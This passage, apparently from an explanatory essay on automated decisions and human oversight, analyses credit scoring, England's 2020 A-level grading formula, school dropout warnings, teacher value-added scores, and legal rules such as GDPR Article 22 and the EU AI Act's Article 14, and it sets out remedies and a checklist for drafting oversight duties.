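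Suppose 100 applicants have full files and 100 have thin ones. In both groups, 50 people are safe, with a 5 per cent risk of default, and 50 are risky, with a 25 per cent risk. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk is 12 per cent or less. With full files, the model identifies all 50 safe people, and they get loans. With thin files, the model is less accurate. The 50 people it rates as safer include 30 safe people and 20 risky ones, so their average risk is 13 per cent. The lender therefore refuses all 100 applicants with thin files.

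The model's estimates are right on average for both groups, so it would pass a calibration audit. But 50 people who would have been good customers are refused because the lender knows so little about them. Refusal also stops them from building a repayment record, so their files stay thin.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals between disadvantaged groups and other applicants by about half. That requires new information, such as rent payments or bank transactions. A loan officer can collect some of it by asking for rent receipts, so keeping a person involved is promising for applicants with little credit history, as long as the lender tests whether the borrowers the officer chooses repay more often than their scores predict.

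### American law on refusals and unequal results

An American lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender has to name the main factors, such as too many recent applications for credit, however complicated its model is. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to say how much each factor counted, so an applicant may learn what hurt her score without learning how to fix it.

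Lenders also have to consider disparate impact, the doctrine behind the Workday case. Coots and colleagues explain that if a borrower shows that a particular practice produces a significant gap between groups, the lender has to justify the practice. They add that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. Charging people more because they don't shop around would not qualify. The doctrine is especially important for automated lending because a bank could discriminate without realising it, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson warn in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*.

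Federal agencies have been abandoning the disparate impact doctrine since President Trump's April 2025 order, which also told them to review pending ECOA cases. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B to say that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Lenders should check the regulation's current wording before relying on either position.

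A change to the regulation would not bind the states, which have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that included an allegation that its lending model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the default rates at their colleges. A lender that stops testing for disparate impact because of the federal change therefore risks liability under state law, and will also miss pricing mistakes like those that affected women on the fintech platform.

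### SCHUFA and the right to an explanation

In Europe, the main dispute has been over who makes the decision when one company produces the score and another grants the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

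The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, she could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to. The German court then had to decide whether national law allowed this scoring.

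The ruling limits the use of the Better Together Argument as a defence, since an agency can't escape responsibility by pointing to a bank employee who almost always follows its score. But it leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. Hiding the score in a random sample of applications would show how many decisions it changes. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a bank, like Dane County's judges, might have made many of the same decisions without the score.

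In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

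The court also ruled on trade secrets, which had kept Eric Loomis from checking the formula behind his COMPAS score. A company that claims that an explanation would reveal a secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

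## Grading, admissions and student warnings by formula

The government cancelled England's summer 2020 exams when the coronavirus pandemic closed the schools. Nobody will ever learn how pupils would have done in them, whereas a lender eventually learns whether the people it accepts repay. Almost 275,000 pupils were due to take A levels, the exams that decide most university places there, and they still needed grades.

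### England's A-level formula

Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to give the grade each pupil would most likely have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. The exam boards then used a formula to adjust the grades. Ofqual gave its reasons in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the interim report it released with the results.

Those reasons are a direct use of the Awful Human Argument. In past research, teachers' predictions were too high about a third of the time and too low about a sixth of the time. In 2020 teachers gave an A or A* (the top grade) to 37.7 per cent of entries, compared with 25.2 per cent in the 2019 exams. Some schools were also more generous than others, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard. The teachers' grades were therefore both biased and noisy. Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings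 because teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting grades.

Even careful teachers could have produced too many high grades. Suppose ten pupils each have a 60 per cent chance of an A and a 40 per cent chance of a B. A teacher who followed the instructions perfectly would submit the most likely grade for each pupil, an A, although only about six would have got one. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

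The formula worked like this:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils got in the subject over the previous few years.
2. Work out how A-level grades in that subject relate, across the country, to pupils' average results at GCSE, the exams they take at 16.
3. Use this relationship to predict grades for the school's past pupils, and then for this year's.
4. Adjust the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions.
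5. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the school is due three A*s, the top three pupils get them.
6. Give each pupil an artificial mark that reflects their place within the grade, and set national grade boundaries that bring the country's results close to the intended total.

The fourth step uses the equation

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got a given grade or better, *p* is the share the national pattern predicts for those pupils, and *q* is the share it predicts for this year's. The last term, *r*, is the share of pupils whose GCSE results are on record, either in the past years or this year, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's own example, 42.7 per cent of past pupils got a B or better, *p* is 38.3 per cent, *q* is 43.7 per cent and *r* is 0.89. The formula therefore gives 47.5 per cent, and 17 of this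 year's 35 pupils get a B or better.

In larger classes, the grades that teachers submitted had no effect at this stage. In small groups, past results were too few to be a reliable guide, so the exam boards used the teachers' grades for the smallest groups and combined them with the formula's grades for groups of up to about 15 pupils.

### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for a subject this year. None of its pupils has got an A or A* in that subject for three years. Nineteen of the 20 have middling GCSEs, like the pupils in earlier years. The other has excellent GCSEs and top marks in every practice exam, and her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*. The school is invented, but the national rates below come from Ofqual's example.

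| | A* | A or better |
|---|---|---|
| The school's past pupils | 0% | 0% |
| Pupils nationally with GCSEs like hers | 36.1% | 78.6% |
| Pupils nationally with GCSEs like her classmates' | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Difference, spread over 20 pupils | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Number of pupils due the grade | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The school is due about a third of an A*, which rounds to none, and about seven-tenths of an A, which rounds to one, so she gets the A. A change in the national boundaries could give her the A*, but the A* boundary would have to fall by 40 per cent of a grade. Her grade also depends on her classmates' GCSE results. If a second pupil in the class had equally good GCSEs, the school would be due 0.71 of an A*, and she would get it.

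An A is a plausible guess from her GCSEs alone. But her practice exams, however good, could not affect the number of A*s at her school. If one in 20 of a school's past pupils had failed, the formula could also fail this year's lowest-ranked pupil, even if the teacher was confident of a pass.

### Accurate on average, unfair to whom?

The boards lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000. They raised 2.2 per cent and left 58.7 per cent unchanged. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. More than a third of those were one grade lower than the teacher's, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

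Ofqual had also tested the formula on the 2019 exams. In 51 of 55 subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 per cent of pupils, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. The one-grade margin is generous, since giving every pupil in 2019 a B would have met it for about 68 per cent of them. The test also assumed that the ranking of pupils within each school was correct. In 2020 teachers could only estimate that ranking, so the formula could correctly predict that a school would get one A and still give it to the wrong pupil.

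The exception for small classes created another problem, because pupils in those classes still benefited from their teachers' generous grading. Exam boards relied wholly on the formula at 71 per cent of schools entering pupils for mathematics, but at only 2 per cent of those entering pupils for German. The share of A and A* grades rose from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent at independent (fee-paying) schools, from 19.8 to 21.8 per cent at comprehensives, and from 20.5 to 20.8 per cent at sixth-form and further education colleges.

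Independent schools gained the most in percentage points. But in proportion to their earlier results, independent schools and comprehensives gained about equally (11 and 10 per cent), while the colleges gained less than 2 per cent. Large classes at the colleges are a likely reason, although these figures do not isolate the effect of class size. Ofqual's report found no evidence that the process introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. That finding is about group averages, so it does not rule out unfair grades for individual pupils, such as those at schools that had never had an A*.

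### The withdrawal

In its *Letter to Heads of Centre* of 27 July 2020, Ofqual told schools that exam boards would determine any adjustments precisely and on the evidence. Ofqual would publish the exact details of the model only on results days, so schools could not check beforehand how the formula would affect an unusual pupil.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Some lost university places because of the lowered grades, and there were protests. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula, and each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). At least 37.7 per cent of entries must therefore have received an A or A*, half as many again as in 2019.

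This was fairer to the strong pupil at the weak school, but it brought back the problem the formula was meant to solve. If two schools had equally good pupils but one had predicted grades more strictly, its pupils could now lose places to the other's. Universities also had to find room for many more applicants who had met the conditions of their offers.

The first premise, that people decide badly, was largely sound here. The second had some support for whole schools, but much less for individuals. The third failed because a grade is supposed to certify what one pupil has achieved, but the formula mainly predicted the distribution of a school's results. The fourth also failed, because exam boards "must follow" the set process under Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, so nobody at a board could make an exception, even for a good reason. Both failures became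 obvious when pupils with strong records opened their results.

Ofqual could have used the formula to decide which schools to question. If a board expected no A*s from a school and received one, it could have asked to see the pupil's work. A school that claimed ten would have had to give a much fuller justification. The boards could not have checked all of the more than 50,000 combinations of school and subject in the two months before results day, but they could have started with the largest differences between the schools' grades and the formula's.

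### Choosing a university class

A university that uses these grades has another problem because it also wants a balanced class. Solove and Matsumi add that no single aim has to dominate, and that even grades and test scores are less neutral than they look because privilege can influence them.

Suppose a university has three places left and four applicants, whose academic scores are 95, 94, 93 and 88. The first three play the piano, and the fourth plays the cello, which the university orchestra lacks. A model that scores applicants one at a time picks the three pianists.

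Solove and Matsumi conclude that machines would find this difficult, but that is too strong, because a program can compare whole classes instead of individuals. If the university says that a first cellist is worth ten extra points, the program will admit her instead of a third pianist. The hard part is deciding how many points she should get. An admissions committee makes the same trade-off without writing it down, and may prefer not to, since rejected applicants could challenge a published figure. So the third premise fails for a model that ranks applicants by predicted grades, but it can hold for one that chooses a whole class, if the university is willing to state what it wants and how much.

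### An AI reader beside a human one

Computers were scoring essays decades before ChatGPT. Developers collect essays that people have marked and fit a model that predicts the mark from features such as length, vocabulary and grammar. The company behind the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, has used such a model alongside a human marker, and has brought in a second person when the two scores differed too much.

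The older scoring programs could give high marks to an essay that had the right features but made no sense. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed this by building a generator that produced fluent nonsense. Current language models are much better at detecting nonsense, but they may still score a polished style above original thought.

Some universities now use AI in a similar way for admissions. In 2025 Virginia Tech, a large public university, announced that an AI model would replace one of the two people who had read each applicant's short essays. If the human and AI scores are too far apart, another person reads the essay. The university said applications had grown and the change would let it give decisions sooner. Its head of admissions also argued that an AI reader is consistent because it does not get tired. Speed is a good reason,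 and the point about tiredness combines both arguments for automation, that people are unreliable readers and that a machine will make their readings more consistent.

Consistency is worth having only if the scores are good. If past readers undervalued essays by applicants who wrote in an unfamiliar style, an AI trained on their scores may do the same. The human reader and the AI would then both score the essay too low, and because their scores matched, it would never reach a third reader.

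A university can test for this by sending a random sample of essays on which the AI and the human reader agree to another person, who should not see either score. It should also compare how often the AI and a person agree with how often two people do, and require the human reader to score each essay before seeing the AI's score. These checks don't show whether essay scores predict who will do well at university or contribute to it. To find that out, the university would need to follow up the students it admits. The third premise is therefore unproven for Virginia Tech's system, but it has not been shown to be false.

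### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Early-warning systems in schools are meant to help students, so they look like a much safer use of prediction than grading or admissions. They are also common. *DMP_AI* (Yang et al., 2024) cites a 2016 report that just over half of American public high schools had one.

Wisconsin's system, which ran from 2012 to 2023, estimated how likely students were to graduate from high school on time. *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) reports that it covered over 225,000 students in grades six to nine. Twice a year, schools received a list of students, each marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The model's inputs included family income and race.

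Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly ten years of data. They found that it sorted students well by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the evidence was too uncertain to show that it had any effect.

One reason may be that the warnings came without a plan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. After 11 years, the state therefore had very little evidence about what might have kept students in school, despite having plenty about who dropped out.

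Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. Suppose the state can pay to mentor 1,000 students, and two schools have 1,000 students each. Students' risks of dropping out range from 25 to 35 per cent at the first school and from 2 to 8 per cent at the second. The 1,000 highest scores all belong to students at the first school, so the state could find the same students by looking only at the schools' dropout rates.

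If there were money for only 100 students, individual scores would help a little. The 100 riskiest students at the first school might include about 35 who would drop out, compared with 30 in a random 100 there. The advantage would be much larger if risk varied mostly within schools. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on entire schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as individual scores. They also suggest remedies, such as more money or training for a struggling school. But a state that relied on them alone could miss a student in serious trouble at a successful school, so teachers there would still need a way to ask for help.

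The argument of Perdomo and colleagues depends on inequality between schools, so a state where schools are more alike could reach the opposite conclusion. The argument can hold even if the individual scores are accurate and the help is useful. Before buying a system, an education department should compare the students selected by individual scores with those selected by school-level data, then test what happens to both groups when they get help.

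There is better evidence for early-warning systems that come with a procedure for acting on the warnings. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues, in which such a system reduced chronic absence and course failure. The schools also followed a set process for reviewing the warnings, choosing help for students and checking whether it worked, so the improvement can't be attributed to the software alone.

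A warning can also harm students. Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup that the system amounted to "already labeling" children without giving them a chance. If a red mark leads a teacher to expect less of a student, it could help cause the predicted failure. This may not have happened often in Wisconsin, but the risk is a reason to show the warning only to staff who will arrange help.

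Wisconsin's system ranked students accurately for years but had no clear effect on how many graduated. This result reflected problems with two premises. The third failed because schools had to decide how to help and the score measured only risk. The sixth, that people use the advice well, had little support.

### Houston's teachers and a number nobody could check

Schools also use formulas to judge teachers. A value-added score compares the test results of a teacher's pupils with the results a model predicted from their earlier scores. If the model predicted a class average of 60 points and the class averaged 57, the teacher's score is −3.

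Such a score can be very noisy. Suppose pupils' results typically fall 10 points above or below the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In a class of 25, these differences mostly cancel out, but the class average will still typically be off by 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). About one in six exactly average teachers would score below −2 by chance in a given year.

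Houston's school district used value-added scores in decisions about dismissing teachers. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers and their union sued, arguing among other things that the district denied them due process because they could not check their scores.

In May 2017 a federal judge refused to throw out that claim before trial. Teachers did not have the data and computer code they needed to recalculate their scores, and even their expert, who had more access than any teacher would get, could not reproduce them. The district did not check SAS's figures itself. The judge was also concerned that correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, because the model compared teachers with one another. The district had said it could not correct one score without having SAS rerun the whole analysis at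 the district's expense.

The judge rejected the teachers' other main constitutional claims, including that using the scores was irrational. A public employer may use a crude measure without violating the Constitution, so the ruling did not establish that value-added scores were inaccurate. The two sides settled later that year, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers had no way to verify.

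Eric Loomis had made a similar complaint about his risk score a year earlier and lost, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that he could check the answers used to calculate it. But a defendant facing prison has at least as much reason to want the formula checked as a teacher facing dismissal.

In Houston, the district could not support the second premise. The scores may have been better than a head teacher's opinion after a few classroom visits, but the district could not show that they were even calculated correctly. The third premise was doubtful too, because a teacher may do a great deal for pupils that a test does not measure. Rubel and colleagues discuss value-added scores in connection with what they call agency laundering, where someone uses a process to avoid answering for a decision. An official who dismisses a teacher over a score that no one can check can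 blame the formula, while the company can say that it only supplied the number. A district could prevent this by giving each teacher the data behind the score, letting an independent expert rerun the model, and requiring a named official to explain any dismissal without relying on the score alone.

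## Choosing what the law should require

The Houston settlement protected the teachers in one school district. A general law has to cover thousands of systems that legislators have never seen, and the easiest rule to apply to all of them is that a person must take part in the decision. Europe, Britain and California all use some version of this rule, but they disagree about when an organisation may decide without one.

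### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court reads this as a general ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation can automate such a decision only if:

- the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person
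- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person explicitly consents.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

Under Article 22, a lender therefore can't use the Awful Human Argument to escape the ban, even if it proves that its model outperforms its loan officers. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can ask an employee to approve whatever the machine decides. Green warns that this gives organisations a reason to add superficial review. European data protection authorities have tried to close the gap by advising that token review doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

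Courts have also become less tolerant of human review in name only. Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, cites a successful appeal by Uber and Ola drivers against decisions made by opaque algorithms that managed, fined and fired workers. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores closed a similar loophole for companies that produce a score but leave it to someone else to refuse credit.

The right to human intervention has a different weakness. It usually helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. A family that loses its benefits in March may not get them back until July, even if the reviewer agrees that the machine was wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that Article 22 also doesn't explain how to judge the quality of the review.

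In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change would make it harder to argue that the automation was unnecessary.

### Oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead allows many automated systems that affect people's lives, but classes them as high-risk and regulates how companies build and use them. The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and public benefits, as well as some used by police and courts.

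Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

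A person doesn't always have to approve every decision. Someone may instead supervise the system and step in only when necessary, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls having a human "on the loop" rather than in it. The rule is much stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

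Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, which is a clear improvement on assuming that people will notice a machine's mistakes. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. The Loomis warnings, for example, didn't help people spot bad predictions. Article 14 also concentrates on what overseers are able to do, so a company could give its staff a stop button, a manual and a training course without finding out whether they catch mistakes.

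Enforcement will provide little evidence for some time. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Regulators could use the delay to test forms of oversight before companies settle on the cheapest one.

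### Looser rules in Britain and a definition in California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there have generally been able to automate significant decisions without needing a contract, a specific law or consent. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted much as before. In every case, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention.

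The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged responsible use of automation, and that simpler rules would support innovation and growth. This is mainly an argument about cost and convenience, so it doesn't depend on machines deciding better than people. It also leaves other laws to deal with the fifth premise, that the machine's errors are no more unfair or widespread than human ones.

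Ng notes that nobody in Britain had used Article 22 successfully, so the practical loss may be smaller than it looks. The new Act also defines a solely automated decision more clearly, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve the decision without really reviewing it is not enough to avoid the safeguards. Ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful.

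California has gone further in defining involvement. Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already automate significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. These rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not decisions by public agencies. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must notify people and generally let them opt out.

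In California, a business doesn't have to let people opt out of an automated decision if they can appeal to a person who can overturn it. It also doesn't have to offer the opt-out for certain hiring and admissions tools that work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. So Californian law accepts human review as a safeguard in some cases and evidence about the machine in others.

### Giving the person a job to do

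Most of these rules require a person without explaining exactly what that person is for. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that machines are consistent and people are flexible, and assumes that a combination will have both strengths. The combination may instead have human slowness and prejudice along with the machine's rigidity.

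One of their examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators took actions that exposed the reactor core, but their instruments showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. A caseworker who sees only a red warning beside someone's name is in a similar position, because she has the power to disagree with the warning but lacks the information to judge when she should.

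Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a person might have. They give examples of the powers that some of these roles require, and the last column of the table extends those examples to all nine.

| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the circumstances | The full file and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A clear alarm, practice and a fallback procedure |
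| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person concerned | Time to meet that person and listen |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for the result | Enough control to deserve the blame |
| Stand-in | Represent other people or human values | A clear idea of whose interests they represent |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on the number of cases |
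| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Only to be present |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Knowledge of the system and of its users |

The roles can conflict. A judge who listens to every defendant may treat them with more respect and still predict less accurately than the machine. If the legislature hasn't said whether respect or accuracy matters more, nobody can tell whether her involvement is a success.

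Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, MIDAS, shows both the value and the limits of human review. It accused people automatically, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed the case.

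The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, but a fall of that size suggests that the reviewers helped. Still, a duty to include a person guarantees little, because an agency could have complied with one and been wrong about 44 of every 100 people it accused. Michigan later agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision. That was better than letting the system decide alone, but the state also needed a system that made fewer false accusations.

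### Can an overseer see discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would protect applicants from a biased AI system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

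Participants who used the fair system made choices with less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had some effect. Improving the machine therefore did more good than relying on the overseer. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system. The experiment involved no real jobs or loans, so professionals might behave differently when the consequences are real. But its result fits the American experiment in which people making hiring choices followed severely biased recommendations.

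Discrimination is hard for an individual reviewer to detect, even if she is looking for it. Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy men and 14 per cent of creditworthy women. A loan officer who reviews 50 of each would expect to see five wrongly refused men and seven wrongly refused women. But nearly a third of the time, she would by chance see at least as many wrongly refused men as women. If the lender looked at 5,000 of each, it would expect 500 men and 700 women, a gap that chance could hardly explain. A law meant to catch this kind of bias should give the task to an auditor who has all the results.

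### When oversight protects the system

Of the 41 policies that Green examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green argues that such policies can fail to help, and can also do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

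An agency can use the Awful Human Argument to justify buying a system and the Better Together Argument to defend it against criticism. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers by calling it objective and precise. When people criticised the algorithm, the agency said it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Oversight also gives the agency someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

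To prevent rubber-stamping, some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. This rule could make decisions worse. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 100 at random to show that she is independent. On average, she corrects 10 mistakes and creates 90 new ones, leaving 820 correct decisions. Green thinks an agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

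Reviewers can still be useful despite this criticism. Michigan's reviewers seem to have prevented many false accusations, and Allegheny County's child protection staff caught many of their tool's errors. But the criticism does show that a reviewer's presence isn't a good reason for a legislator to approve a system that would otherwise fail.

### Four remedies

A lawmaker who is dissatisfied with a general oversight duty has at least four alternatives, each of which depends on different assumptions.

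| Remedy | What it needs to work | Premise it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Right to a human decision | Capable staff with time and real discretion, and people who know their rights | Doubt about the fourth, that nothing necessary disappears with discretion. If the person only reviews the machine's output, it also needs the sixth, that people use its advice well |
| Right to a well-calibrated machine decision | Technical standards, access to data and a regulator or court that can enforce them | The second and fifth, that the machine decides better and its errors are no more unfair or widespread. It also needs the third, a suitable target |
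| Proof before adoption | Independent tests and a public body willing to refuse | It assumes none of them and makes the agency prove those its plan needs, including the sixth if staff will use the advice |
| Prohibition | A clear definition and a tolerable alternative | The failure of at least one premise in a way that better software can't fix, usually the third or fourth |

The case of Catherine Taylor shows the appeal of a right to a human decision. She was refused federal housing assistance in Arkansas after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq (2020) repeats her story in *A Right to a Human Decision* but argues that it doesn't justify a general right.

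Huq considers whether a right to a human decision would improve accuracy, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure that people are judged as individuals, or benefit society more widely. In his view, none of these aims requires a person to make every decision. Frequent audits would be a more reliable check on officials who trust machines too much than waiting for individuals to complain. And if machines give governments and large companies too much power, scattered individuals with a right to object are unlikely to change that.

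He also warns that people can do worse than a model. In 2018 residents' objections led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a model that was good at finding dangerous water pipes, and the city's new method found far fewer. Choosing which pipes to replace doesn't require a hearing, as sentencing a person does, so the example has little bearing on sentencing, but it shows that returning to human judgment can also harm people.

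Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet its industry's usual performance standards. He also wants the standard to include due process, privacy and equality, so "calibrated" means more here than having accurate probabilities. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

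But an industry's usual standard may be low. Pretrial tools have similar, modest accuracy, so a court could meet that standard without knowing whether its tool is more accurate than its judges. An applicant can't tell from one refusal whether a system is well calibrated, so the right would be of little use without access to data about other applicants.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues for this kind of right over ordinary appeals, which can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system marks 1,000 exams and gives 50 pupils too low a grade and 50 too high a grade. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Ten of the pupils with low grades appeal and win, but so do 20 pupils whose grades were correct and whose parents argued well. The total number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 110. This is a good reason to check the whole system after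 a run of successful appeals, but not to deny the ten pupils an appeal.

Huq excludes decisions that have an ethical component, too little data or no sound target to predict, as when judging a teacher's contribution to her pupils. His proposal therefore suits lending much better than sentencing. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a narrower alternative for people whom a rule fits badly. It would take into account how far the rule considers the individual, how uncertain the rule is and how much harm a mistake would do.

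Green would require the agency to justify a system before anyone is harmed. It would have to publish a report showing that the system is reliable, that the decision doesn't need more discretion than the system allows, and that staff can oversee it. Developers would test their oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

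This is the best of the four for high-stakes government decisions, because it tests the premises instead of assuming them. Its main drawback is delay. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people a month and a sound system would halve that number. A year spent on approval would mean 600 avoidable refusals. Green limits the procedure to decisions above a certain level of importance, but a legislature should also set deadlines and require the agency to report its present error rate, so that the existing human procedure is evaluated as well as the new system.

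Prohibition makes sense where no plausible improvement would make a system acceptable. France bans automated decisions by courts, and the AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Green wants similar "red lines" for police facial recognition, partly because a more accurate system could be an even more powerful surveillance tool. But the AI Act's ban again depends on the word "solely", and it allows systems that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. If a ban allows the same score once an official signs off on it, the legislature still has to decide what the official must do.

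### Drafting an oversight duty

A legislator who decides to require oversight can use this checklist.

1. **State the role.** Name the decision and say whether the person is there to correct errors, hear the applicant, give reasons or do something else. If there are several roles, say which takes priority.
2. **Judge the system separately.** Don't let the operator excuse a high error rate by promising that staff will catch the errors.
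3. **Give the reviewer matching powers.** Someone who corrects errors needs the full file, the authority to change the result and protection from punishment for disagreeing.
4. **Pay for the time.** If an agency makes 12,000 decisions a year and a proper review takes 20 minutes, it needs 4,000 hours, or more than two full-time staff.
5. **Test the reviewers.** Before adoption and regularly afterwards, add fictional cases with known mistakes. Publish the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and the share of correct results that they wrongly reverse, but don't set a quota for overrides.
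6. **Give discrimination to an auditor.** The auditor should have the results for every group, including the decisions that reviewers changed.
7. **Make the review easy to reach.** Tell people about the decision in plain language, explain how to challenge it, and suspend serious consequences until the review is over wherever this is safe.
8. **Put responsibility where the control is.** Name a senior official who answers for choosing the system. Hold the reviewer responsible only for mistakes she had the information and authority to prevent.
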